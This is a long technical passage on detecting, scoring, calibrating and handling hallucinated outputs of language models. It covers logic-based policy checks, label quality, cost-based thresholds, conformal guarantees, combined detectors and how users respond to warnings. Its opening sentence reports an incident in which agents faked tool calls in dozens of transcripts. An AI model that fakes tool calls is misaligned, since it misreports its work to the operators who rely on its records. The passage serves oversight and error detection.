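All these comparisons need a log that the agent can't alter. Smyth and colleagues cite an incident that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated, in which at least 96 of about 1,300 agent transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls. The safest records come directly from the database or payment system, and if they are signed, an outsider can check that nobody has changed them since they were signed.

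### Checking answers with logic

When written rules set out who qualifies for something, a program can check an answer's reasoning against them. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a tool for this called Automated Reasoning checks. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, a customer uploads a document containing its rules, and language models turn them into variables and logical formulas, which the customer reviews and tests. At run time, language models translate each question and answer into the same variables. A solver, which is a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then decides whether the answer fits the rules.

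Take a school that accepts late homework only with a doctor's note and at most seven days after the deadline. For homework that is late, the rule is

accept ↔ (note ∧ days ≤ 7)

Here "accept" and "note" are each true or false, and "days" is a number. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ↔ means the two sides are either both true or both false.

A student writes, "I have a doctor's note. Can I hand in my essay ten days late?" The model answers yes. This exchange translates to note = true, days = 10 and accept = true. Ten days is over the rule's limit of seven, so the right side of the rule is false, and "accept" must be false. The answer contradicts the rule, so the solver finds it invalid.

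If the model answers no, the translation has accept = false. To check this, the solver looks for a case in which the rule and the student's facts hold but the school accepts the essay. No such case exists, so the answer follows from the policy, and the solver finds it valid.

Now suppose the student doesn't say how late the essay is, and the model answers yes. The solver finds that this answer would be right if the essay were, for example, three days late, but wrong if it were ten days late. The answer is consistent with the policy but rests on an unstated assumption. The AWS service never blocks answers itself, but it reports this result, and the application can then ask the student how late the essay is.

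The solver can check only what the translation contains. AWS gives the example of a student who says, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the service may mark the statement as valid.

Ordinary language is also ambiguous. If a school rule requires "a doctor's note or a parent's letter and the teacher's consent", consent could be needed in both cases or only with the letter. *FOL-Proof* (2026) certifies a translation into logic if it is logically equivalent to at least one of the sentence's acceptable readings. The method reports no match if a full search finds none, and abstains if the search is inconclusive. A certified translation may still match a reading that the school did not intend.

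AWS tries to catch translation errors by translating more than once and checking whether the versions are logically equivalent. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applies the same method to medical devices and finds that repeated translation exposes hidden ambiguity. Like other forms of repeated sampling, this method misses errors that all the versions share. If every translation counts calendar days when the school means school days, the versions will agree but be wrong. For customers who often get ambiguous translations, AWS added a tool in June 2026 that refines the descriptions of their variables (*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, AWS, 2026).

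AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The technical paper, *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025), makes a narrower claim of soundness above 99% and a near-zero false positive rate in identifying valid statements. A false positive here is an invalid statement that the service calls valid, which the detector sections above call a missed error. By this measure, the service very rarely approves a statement that doesn't follow from the policy. Soundness doesn't measure how many correct answers the service approves, so a service that approved only three answers in a thousand, all of them rightly, would score perfectly but be of little use. An answer can also be valid under the policy and still be wrong,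 because the policy may be out of date.

Formal checking works best in mathematics, where definitions are already exact. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small program checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Someone must still confirm that the formal statement is the intended one. In Lean, for example, subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The equation a − b + b = a therefore holds for all integers but not for all of Lean's natural numbers, where 3 − 5 + 5 is 5. A valid proof can establish something other than what its author meant, although checking one statement is much less work than checking a long proof.

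The same limit applies to formal proof outside mathematics. *interwhen* (2026) turns policy rules into checking programs and uses Lean to prove that each program matches its specification. A language model writes that specification from the policy, and the proof doesn't show that the specification matches the policy.

### Choosing checks for a product

Whether a claim can be checked depends on what kind of claim it is, and one reply can contain several kinds. Suppose an airline's assistant writes: "I've cancelled booking K7Q2 and refunded $240. You cancelled within 24 hours, so there is no fee. The airport is quieter on Tuesdays."

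| Part of the reply | Check | Error that would still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Booking K7Q2 | Look it up under the customer's name | The customer meant another booking |
| Cancelled and refunded | Compare with the booking and payment records | The customer had only asked what cancelling would cost |
| $240 | Recompute from the fare paid | The fare on record is wrong |
| No fee | Apply the fee rule to the recorded times | The rule is out of date |
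| Quieter on Tuesdays | None of these | Any |

To check a claim, the operator needs a record or rule that doesn't come from the model, and a program that can pick out the claim. Records are often available, but picking a claim out of free text may take another language model, which can misread it. A more reliable method is to have the assistant fill in separate fields for the booking, the action and the amount, and to generate the sentence from those fields after the checks. Because a refund is hard to reverse, the operator should check the fee rule and the arithmetic before the payment. The comparison with the payment record can only happen afterwards.

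Past mistakes are a good guide to which checks are worth building. If most of an airline's known errors are wrong fees, formally translating the fee rule is worth the effort. None of these checks will help much with remarks like the one about Tuesdays. If those are the main problem, the airline could compare them with its own documents, use an uncertainty score, or stop the assistant from making them.

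## Testing a detector and setting its threshold

An operator tests a detector by running it on outputs that people or programs have already labelled right or wrong. If many of the labels are wrong, the test is a poor measure of how well the detector works.

### Labelling the test outputs

Researchers often need labels for thousands of answers, so many use a program to compare each answer with a reference answer. ROUGE-L, a common measure of word overlap, finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, then divides its length separately by the length of the answer and the length of the reference. The score is the harmonic mean of the two fractions. Researchers usually count answers that score below 0.3 as hallucinations.

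Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "The capital of France is Paris". The fractions are 1/6 and 1, which gives a score of 0.29, so a correct answer counts as a hallucination. If the reference is "12 May 1937" and the model writes "12 May 1938", the score is 0.67 and the wrong date counts as correct.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared such labels with human judgement. Three people assessed 200 answers that the open model Mistral 7B had given to questions from NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches. Agreement with their verdicts was 0.142 for ROUGE-L and 0.723 for GPT-4o-mini acting as a judge. Both methods had a recall of 0.957, but precision was 0.401 for ROUGE-L and 0.736 for the judge. If agreement means Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, all these figures fit a sample with 70 wrong answers. In that case, both methods caught 67 of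 the 70, but ROUGE-L also marked 100 correct answers as wrong, and the judge marked 24. The researchers deliberately included answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the gap is probably wider than it would be in a random sample.

Poor labels can make a detector look much better than it is. Perplexity, a score based on average token probability, had an AUROC of 0.852 on Mistral's NQ-Open answers with ROUGE-L labels and 0.584 with the judge's labels. Semantic entropy's AUROC fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729. On Llama 3.1 8B, both detectors' average AUROCs hardly changed, so the size of the problem depends on the model.

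Answer length explains part of this. Mistral's wrong answers tended to be longer, and answers of more than 100 tokens consistently scored below 0.3 whether or not they were right. Repeating sentences in the answers, which added no information, raised AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.964. With the judge's labels, the average length of ten sampled answers still had a mean AUROC of 0.713 on Mistral, close to the 0.732 for semantic entropy and above the 0.694 for Eigenscore, a more complex method that uses internal activations. An operator should therefore compare any detector with answer length before adopting it.

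Other automatic labels can also be wrong. Datta and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. This rule agreed with human judgement in more than 95% of the English cases they checked and more than 88% of those in other languages, so the labels may explain some of the difference in a detector's scores between languages. Human labels can be unreliable too. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, found so many errors in crowd workers' labels from earlier studies that they labelled their own test data.

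Label errors matter most when wrong outputs are rare. Suppose 40 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and 5% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the correct ones are mislabeled. Then 38 wrong outputs and 48 correct ones are labeled as wrong. A perfect detector flags exactly the 40 wrong outputs, but it flags only 38 of the 86 outputs labeled as wrong, so its measured recall is 44%.

A test also needs enough errors to measure recall. If 5% of outputs are wrong, an operator has to label about 1,000 outputs to find 50 errors. Even then, a measured recall of 72% could easily be off by 12 percentage points in either direction. The sample must include outputs that the detector did not flag, because labeling only flagged outputs measures the detector's precision but not how many errors it missed.

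### False alarms when errors are rare

On long answers, the best probe Obeso's group tested had an AUROC of 0.90 and caught 72% of errors at a false positive rate of 10%. The table applies those rates to 1,000 claims.

| | 50 claims wrong | 300 claims wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims flagged | 36 | 216 |
| Correct claims flagged | 95 | 70 |
| Precision | 27% | 76% |

With 50 wrong claims, nearly three-quarters of the flags are false alarms. In general, if a share π of claims is wrong,

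precision = recall × π / (recall × π + false positive rate × (1 − π))

When 5% of claims are wrong, the detector would need a false positive rate of at most 3.8% at the same recall for half of its flags to be right.

Error rates can vary widely within one product. In Cherif's small test, the share of hallucinated answers was 37 times higher in the worst subject than in the best. If every subject has the same threshold, most flags could be right in one subject and wrong in another.

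AUROC can also be a poor guide to how a detector performs at the threshold an operator would choose, because it averages over all thresholds, including those with far too many false alarms. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) reports that, for Llama 2 13B, a detector that compares the wording of repeated answers had an AUROC of 0.87 on trivia questions but caught only 30% of hallucinations at a false positive rate of 10%. Semantic entropy had a slightly lower AUROC, 0.85, on a set of conversational questions, but caught 57% at the same false positive rate.

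### Choosing a threshold from costs

A detector with low precision can still be useful, because whether a flag is worth checking depends on how much effort the check takes and how much harm a missed error would do.

Suppose a person can review any output at cost c, a missed error costs m on average, and p is the probability that a particular output is wrong. Reviewing it costs c. Letting it through costs p × m on average. Review is therefore cheaper when c < p × m, which means

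p > c / m

If a review costs $4 and a missed error costs $100, the operator should review every output with more than a 4% chance of being wrong. Yang and colleagues trace this kind of rule to a 1970 paper in which Chow weighed the cost of a classifier's mistakes against the cost of declining to classify.

The rule assumes the reviewer catches every error and can correct it at no extra cost. If reviewers catch only a share q of errors, the threshold rises to c / (q × m). For example, if q is 80%, the threshold is 5% instead of 4%.

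At these costs, the detector is worth using on the 1,000 claims with 50 errors, despite its false alarms. Reviewing nothing would cost $5,000 in missed errors, and reviewing everything would cost $4,000. Reviewing only the 131 flagged claims would cost $524, plus $1,400 for the 14 errors the detector missed, or $1,924 in total. But if a missed error cost only $10, reviewing the flagged claims would cost $664 in total, which is more than the $500 cost of reviewing nothing.

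### Turning scores into probabilities

The cost rule works only with calibrated probabilities. For example, about 4% of the outputs given a 4% chance of being wrong must actually be wrong. Most detector scores aren't calibrated probabilities. Semantic entropy can exceed 1, so it isn't a probability, and a probe's output reflects the mix of right and wrong examples in its training data.

The simplest way to turn a score into a probability of error is to sort labelled outputs into bands by score and count the errors in each band. If 12 of 300 outputs with a semantic entropy between 0.2 and 0.4 were wrong, the operator can estimate that a new output in that band has a 4% chance of being wrong. This method needs many labelled outputs, because each band must contain enough errors for a reliable estimate.

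Temperature scaling needs fewer labels because it fits only one number. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, name it as a standard method. For a probe, it divides the total z, from which the probe computes its probability, by a constant T:

p = sigmoid(z / T)

The operator chooses the T that makes the labels of a held-out set most probable. If the probe is overconfident, T is above 1. With T = 2, for example, a z of 2 gives a probability of 0.73 instead of 0.88. Platt scaling is similar but also adds a constant, which can raise or lower all the probabilities together. Neither method changes the order of the scores, so AUROC stays the same.

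A probe trained on equal numbers of right and wrong answers will overstate the probability of an error for a model that is wrong 5% of the time. If only the proportion of wrong answers has changed, the operator can correct for this using odds, the probability of an error divided by the probability of no error. The odds of an error were 1 to 1 in training and are 1 to 19 in use, so the operator divides the probe's odds by 19. A probability of 0.88 then becomes 0.28.

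Researchers often check calibration with the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the predicted and actual error rates across the bands, weighted by the number of outputs in each. Semantic entropy had the lowest error in Cherif's study, 0.083, after its inverted scores were corrected, but asking the model to assess its own answer was better at detecting wrong outputs.

### Selective prediction

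Some operators find it easier to name an acceptable error rate than to put a number on the harm an error does. In selective prediction, the system answers if the detector's score is at or below a threshold and abstains otherwise. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) describes the central problem as answering as many questions as possible while keeping the error rate among those answers within a limit.

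Suppose an operator sorts 1,000 labelled answers from lowest to highest risk score and wants at most 5% of the accepted answers to be wrong. The last column gives an upper limit on the true error rate at 95% confidence.

| Answers accepted | Wrong | Error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 500 | 15 | 3% | 4.6% |
| First 600 | 24 | 4% | 5.6% |
| First 700 | 35 | 5% | 6.6% |
| First 800 | 64 | 8% | 9.8% |

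*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest rule: choose the highest threshold that meets the target on the labelled answers. Here, that rule would accept the first 700 answers.

This rule can select a threshold that met the target by luck. With a target of 5%, each wrong answer accepted must be offset by 19 correct ones. As the threshold rises, the error rate among accepted answers goes up and down, and the rule picks the last threshold at which the rate happens to be low enough. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, constructed a case in which even a slightly stricter version of the rule misses its target on new data from the same source.

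One remedy is to use the upper limit instead of the measured error rate, as *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) does. With the upper limit, only the first 500 answers in the table qualify, so the system answers half the questions instead of 70%. Strictly, the limits should be a little wider, because the operator picks the best of several thresholds.

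Wang and colleagues instead start from a cautious threshold and test on separate data whether its error rate is below the target by a clear margin. They then raise the threshold past only as many further labelled answers as could all be wrong without using up that margin. Suppose the cautious threshold accepts the answers to half of all questions, 2% of those answers are wrong, the target is 5%, and the operator has 1,000 labelled answers for the final step. Their formula lets the threshold rise past at most 14 more answers. The guarantee holds on average, but the gain is small when the starting margin is small.

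A given detector cannot meet some target error rates. Phillips and colleagues tested Ministral 8B on biomedical questions and found that entropy-based scores could not bring the error rate down to 15% unless the system refused to answer almost every question. Some wrong answers scored as low as the lowest-scoring correct ones, so a stricter threshold removed correct answers but not those errors.

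### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to derive a statistical guarantee from any score, even a poor one. Mohri and Hashimoto applied it to long answers, where a system can delete doubtful claims instead of refusing to answer. Their procedure has five steps.

1. The operator collects n questions of the kind it expects in use and has the model answer them.
2. A language model splits each answer into claims, and people label every claim.
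3. A scoring method rates how likely each claim is to be true. One of their methods counts how many of five further answers repeat the claim.
4. For each answer, the operator finds the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim.
5. The operator sorts these n cut-offs from lowest to highest and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable share of answers with a false claim. In use, the system deletes every claim that scores below this cut-off and joins the rest into a new answer.

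Suppose an answer makes a true claim that all five further answers repeat, a false claim that three repeat, and a true claim that two repeat. Only a cut-off above three removes the false claim, and it also removes the second true claim.

With 99 questions and α at 10%, step 5 takes the 90th lowest cut-off. If a new question comes from the same source as the 99, the cut-off it needs is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 cut-offs. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and in those cases the system removes every false claim. This argument assumes that the new question is no different in kind from the labelled ones, as if someone had shuffled them all together, which is called exchangeability. The argument works even with random scores, but the system would then have to delete far more claims.

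One test used GPT-4 and 50 labelled questions from each of three sets: biographies, Google queries and maths problems. Only about a quarter of the original biographies contained no false claim, but this rose to about 80% when the system deleted around half of the claims. On Google queries, deleting roughly a quarter of the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim by about 15 percentage points. On maths problems, deleting only about 10% of the claims produced a similar gain.

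The guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of labelled questions, but an operator has only one set. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 questions into 25 for calibration and 25 for testing, the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Some of this variation comes from having only 25 test questions, and larger sets reduce it.

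An answer with no claims left counts as correct. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that strict targets produced many empty or uninformative answers. They recommend also reporting how many answers keep at least one claim and whether enough remains to answer the question. In their tests, a small entailment model scored claims as well as much larger language models, with far less computation.

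A system can also make a claim less specific instead of deleting it. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) uses a similar calibration step to decide when to do this. Over 500 runs per dataset, the error rate stayed close to the target.

### When the guarantee fails

A conformal guarantee no longer holds once live outputs differ from the labelled ones. Chen and colleagues set cut-offs using claims that GPT-4 wrote, then applied those cut-offs to answers from a small open model. The share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly on maths problems. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought the share back to the target, but it left many more answers empty, and an operator wouldn't know in advance how many false claims to add.

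Changing only a model's settings after calibration can make the calibration unreliable. Doula and Mühlhäuser tested this with multiple-choice questions, for which a conformal method returns a set of options that should contain the right one 90% of the time. They kept the questions and trained models the same but varied the temperature and the quantization, which is how coarsely the system rounds the model's numbers to save memory. On MMLU-Pro, a hard exam, they fixed the settings in use and compared different calibration settings. On average across eight small models, the sets contained the right option 90.2% of the time when the calibration settings matched those in use, but 63.9% when they differed. The worst case was 50.8%.

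The effect was not always this large. Some mismatches did little harm, and others produced sets that contained the right option more often than necessary. An operator can guard against mismatches by calibrating separately for each setting it might use and adopting the most cautious threshold. This preserves the guarantee for all of those settings but makes the sets larger and less useful. This precaution doesn't help if a provider changes to a setting the operator never tested.

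A guarantee can also hold overall but fail for some users. Suppose 90% of accepted answers are in English and 3% of these are wrong, while the other 10% are in Urdu and 23% of those are wrong. The overall error rate is 5%. Group-conditional methods aim to meet the target within each group, which requires labelled examples from each.

### Combining detectors

Two detectors can do better together if they make different mistakes. Phillips and colleagues combined measures of uncertainty with a correctness probe, a classifier that uses the model's activations on the question to predict whether its answer will be right. Which signal worked better depended on the model, as these AUROCs on trivia questions show.

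| Model | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Many of Qwen's answers, right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of zero. Among these, the probe often gave the wrong answers higher risk scores than the right ones. Phillips and colleagues fed both signals into a logistic regression, which learns a weight for each from labelled examples. On average across the four models, this improved AUROC on all three question sets and usually brought error rates closer to their targets. The main exception was on the medical questions, the hardest set, where adding the probe to semantic entropy did not reliably help meet the targets. The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters and gave short answers, so the results may not hold for larger models or long text.

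Li and colleagues combined four scores without training a classifier. All four measure how much repeated answers differ. Flagging an answer whenever any of four detectors raises an alarm could increase a false positive rate of 10% to as much as 40%, so their method requires stronger evidence from each. It first converts every score to a p-value:

p-value = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (1 + number of calibration scores)

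The calibration scores come from questions that the model answered correctly. A p-value of 0.01 means that about 1% of those questions scored at least as high as the new one. For a false positive rate of 10%, the method flags the answer if the lowest of the four p-values is at most 0.012, the second lowest at most 0.024, the third at most 0.036 or the highest at most 0.048 (these thresholds leave out a small safety factor). An answer can therefore be flagged for one extreme score or for four moderately high ones.

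At a false positive rate of 10%, the combination caught 57% to 71% of hallucinations on conversational questions and 82% to 91% on trivia, depending on the model. On trivia, it beat every individual score for three of the four models. On conversational questions, it never came first but was always within 4.4 percentage points of the best score. Its main benefit is that an operator doesn't have to know in advance which score will suit the operator's model and questions.

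The test has several weaknesses. Li and colleagues adjusted the thresholds to produce the 10% rate instead of relying on the formula, and they say that 1,000 calibration questions are too few for their strong guarantee. They also used ROUGE-L for the labels and counted a question as safe only if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers passed. This labelling rule tended to count questions with widely varying answers as hallucinations, which favours scores that measure variation.

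### Theoretical limits

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) asked in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* whether automatic detection is possible even in principle. Their mathematical model includes a list of possible worlds, each defined by which statements are true in it. The detector is given the list but not told which world is real. It receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the language model would produce a given statement. It succeeds if, after some finite time, it always gives the right verdict on whether the language model ever produces a false statement.

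They proved that this is possible only if a learner could eventually work out the real world from true statements alone. Most lists of worlds don't allow that. Suppose statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a model asserts all of them. In one world they are all true, and in each of the others only the first few are. However many true statements the detector has seen, those after the highest number it has seen could all be true or all be false, so it could be wrong whenever it decides that the model is safe.

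Labelled false statements remove this difficulty. The detector checks whether the model would produce any of them, and eventually finds one if the model does produce false statements. Karbasi and colleagues conclude that expert-labelled examples of errors are essential for training detectors.

The result is less discouraging for operators than the title suggests. It concerns judging a whole model, while a run-time detector scores one answer at a time and can be useful without always being right. The impossibility proof also assumes that the detector has no other source of information, such as documents that might contradict an answer. The positive result assumes perfect labels and unlimited computation and time. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and whether detection is still possible when some labels are wrong.

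## What the system does when an output is flagged

The operator has five main options for handling flagged outputs and can use different ones for different kinds of output.

| Response | When it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold the answer | An error would do serious or lasting harm | Users also lose correct answers that the detector flags by mistake |
| Answer again with retrieved documents | A searchable source can settle the question | It takes longer, and the new answer may be worse |
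| Correct only the flagged part | A long answer is mostly right | Conclusions based on that part may stay wrong |
| Show the answer with a warning | Users can check it themselves | They may ignore the warning or distrust the whole answer |
| Pass it to a person | Mistakes are expensive and the answer can wait | It is slow and uses up staff time |

HaluGate, vLLM's checking system, lets the operator choose for each type of request whether to block a flagged answer, add a warning to the text, pass the warning to the application as data, or only record the flag. Passing the warning as data is the most flexible choice, because the application can then block an answer that contradicts its source but show one that is unverified.

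### When to run the check

Checking an answer before the user sees any of it is the safest choice, but it can add much more delay than the check itself takes. Most chat products display text as the model writes it, so users normally start reading almost at once. If the system holds the answer back until it is complete, they have to wait for the model to finish writing. The wait is unavoidable for payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to undo.

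A detector that scores tokens as they appear can stop a wrong answer part-way, as in the SimpleQA halting experiment, but the user may already have read a false claim by then. As a compromise, the system can hold back each sentence until it passes, though this can't catch a sentence that a later one contradicts.

Checking an output after delivery adds no delay and leaves time for slow web searches. It suits an operator who wants to measure the error rate, but it doesn't help a user who has already acted on the answer.

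### Checking in stages

An operator can save time and money by running a cheap check on every output and a costly one only on what the cheap check flags. Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong. The cheap check flags 10% of all outputs, including 70% of the wrong ones. The costly check sends 20% of the flagged outputs to a person, including 90% of the wrong ones it received, and clears the rest. The person recognises every error among the outputs they receive.

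| Stage | Outputs checked | Wrong outputs among them | Wrong outputs caught | Time per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap check | 10,000 | 200 | 140 | 0.1 seconds |
| Costly check | 1,000 | 140 | 126 | 4 seconds |
| Human review | 200 | 126 | 126 | 10 minutes |

The average added delay is

0.1 + 10% × 4 + 2% × 600 = 12.5 seconds

Human review accounts for 12 seconds of the average added delay. No single output is delayed by the average amount, because 9,000 outputs take an extra 0.1 seconds, 800 take an extra 4.1 seconds and 200 take a little over ten minutes longer. If each review takes three minutes of work and the rest of the wait is queueing, the 200 reviews need ten hours of staff time.

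The two checks together catch 126 of the 200 errors, or 63%. The first check passed 60 of the other 74, so even a perfect second check couldn't raise the total above 140. The first check therefore needs high recall, and its false alarms matter less because the second check removes most of them. Letting the first check flag 20% of outputs instead of 10% would add only 0.4 seconds to the average delay, plus the time for any extra human reviews.

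Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built a system that repairs only the answers it flags. Their first detector flagged 916 of 2,700 answers. It missed 203 of the 943 answers in which people had marked unsupported text, so the system never tried to repair them.

A system can also choose which check to run based on the question instead of the output. Cherif sent the 40% of questions that looked least risky to an entailment model and the rest to methods that sample five answers. Using the best method on every question would have taken about 1.7 times as much computation. The estimated AUROC fell from 0.688 to 0.634, and the lower figure is an upper bound because Cherif assumed that the system sorts questions by risk correctly.

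### Correcting and regenerating answers

Correction removes many errors but also creates some. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, tracked individual claims from the first answer to the final one. GPT-5.4 answered 160 cardiology questions from memory. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into claims and compared them with passages from European guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the claims that GPT-4.1-mini had rejected, in up to three rounds. With four ways of retrieving passages and three runs of each, the experiment produced 1,920 final answers.

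The researchers examined all 606 of the checker's first-round rejections by hand and found that only 284 concerned claims that were wrong. Many rejections were repeats, and the 606 covered 160 distinct claims. Of these claims, 59 were wrong, and the system cleanly corrected 38 of them. Another 75 agreed with the guidelines, and the checker had rejected them by mistake. Rewriting turned 15 of these 75 into errors and weakened 17 more. The final answers contained 49 known errors, including 17 that correction had introduced.

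Of the final answers, 32 (1.7%) had a known error. This understates the true error rate because it counts only claims that the checker still rejected at the end. A physician reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the checker's verdicts and found five wrong. From this, the researchers estimate that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 claims. That is roughly one for every four answers, though the number of wrong claims could be as low as 95 or as high as 963.

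A second checker could prevent some of the damage. When GPT-5.4 judged the same claims and passages, its verdicts would have prevented the rewrite in 45.5% of the cases where rewriting did harm. But it also failed to reject 50 of the 284 real errors, so a system that rewrites only when both checkers reject a claim would leave more errors in place. Disagreement between the checkers is still a good reason to have a person review the claim. Among the claims that the first checker accepted and the physician reviewed, 3 of the 11 that GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89.

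The way a system edits a flagged claim can affect how much unsupported text it removes and how much of the original answer it keeps. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared deleting unsupported claims, replacing them with text from the source, and rewriting them. One answer stated, "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison", but the source mentioned only the possible prison term. Deletion removed the whole claim, while rewriting kept the part about prison. According to one of three judge models, 91.4% of the flagged answers contained unsupported text before repair. This fell to 65.3% with deletion, 69.1% with replacement and 70.5% with rewriting. Deletion kept 64.3% of the original text and rewriting kept 80.1%.

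All three judges ranked the methods in the same order, but they gave widely different effect sizes and often marked errors in answers that people had marked as clean. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the percentages. The system edited 83.5% of the 176 clean answers that the first detector had flagged by mistake, because its claim checker had a precision of only 40%.

Answering again from scratch carries the same risk and may not correct the error. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) points out that rewording the question corrects some wrong answers, but others recur whatever the wording. Correcting the recurring errors requires new evidence or a different model.

 

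In *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026), GPT-3.5 wrote new answers to maths problems whenever a checker judged the first answer wrong. With guidance from stored reflections, 38.6% of wrong answers became right and 4.5% of right answers became wrong. A method that had the model revise its own work over four rounds made 14.0% of right answers wrong.

Regeneration is worthwhile only if the model errs often enough. If the better method's rates held for a model that gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong, it would fix about 19 wrong answers and spoil about 43 right ones. It would break even only if about 10% of the original answers were wrong. GPT-3.5 is an old model and newer ones may do better, but an operator should measure both rates before turning regeneration on.

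Precise feedback makes correction more effective. In *FactSelfCheck* (2025), telling the model which facts were doubtful raised the share of factual sentences from 23% to 31%, while pointing out whole doubtful sentences raised it only to 25%. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) gave models their own flagged statements along with the type of each error. All but the smallest model used this feedback, and none became measurably worse. However, a judge had already found the errors, which is usually harder than correcting them.

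After correcting one part of an answer, a system should check the rest again, because the conclusion can still be wrong. *PHRBench* (2026) describes a model that was given the false statement that dry heat kills microorganisms by freezing their fluids. The model rejected the statement but then chose protein coagulation as the mechanism, while the answer key gave oxidation.

### How people respond to warnings

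A general disclaimer seems to have very little effect. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), 186 medical students diagnosed three ambiguous cases and then saw advice, attributed to ChatGPT, that disagreed with their diagnosis. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with a prominent warning and 15.3% without one. Both diagnoses were plausible in every case, so the trial measured whether the warning made students more cautious, not whether it helped them spot errors.

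Warnings work better when they point to particular details. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) asked 120 people to compare cars with the help of a language model. In one task the model usually gave a wrong measurement. Only 26% of participants chose the right car when they saw plain text, compared with 53% when the system marked low-confidence numbers in red and 58% when it also marked high-confidence numbers in green. Many of those who saw the colours asked a follow-up question before deciding. The researchers arranged the tasks so that red usually marked a real error, which is not guaranteed with a live detector.

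*Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025) compared tailored warnings with a standard one. When answers contained many hallucinations, participants were right 81% of the time with tailored warnings, 69% with the standard warning and 56% with none, though the sample was small.

In an experiment with 4,927 participants representative of US adults, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) found that highlighting uncertain passages lowered trust in AI search results, even when the display also marked passages in which the AI had high confidence. Participants who saw highlighting also spent less time evaluating the results. Invalid reference links raised trust about as much as valid ones, so a system that answers again with sources should check those sources before showing them.

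Reviewers may stop paying attention to flags if many of them are false. In *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces* (Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann, 2025), 36 people corrected speech transcripts while the recording played. About 6% of the words were wrong. When the software underlined about 4% of the words, the odds that participants changed an error were 2.64 times higher if it was underlined. When the software underlined 13% to 21% of the words, most of the underlined words must have been correct, and underlining had no significant effect on which errors participants changed.

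Neither few nor many underlines improved the transcripts overall. Participants removed 47% of the errors when there were no underlines, 48% when there were few and 45% when there were many. The underlines seem to have shifted participants' attention from some errors to others, although people who can replay a recording might have more attention to spare.

That result fits a concern about unflagged text. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that readers may assume the system has checked everything it didn't highlight, including the consistent errors that uncertainty scores miss. The paper bases this warning on reasoning about the interface, not on a user test. Evidence that people miss unmarked errors is stronger. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial of 44 physicians with 20 hours of AI training. Those who could consult advice containing deliberate errors scored significantly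 lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who could consult error-free advice.

More helpful displays tell users what to do about a flag. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a display that ranked the doubtful parts of long answers, explained each doubt and suggested how to respond. The 18 participants checked answers more efficiently and reported a lower workload with this display than with plain confidence cues.

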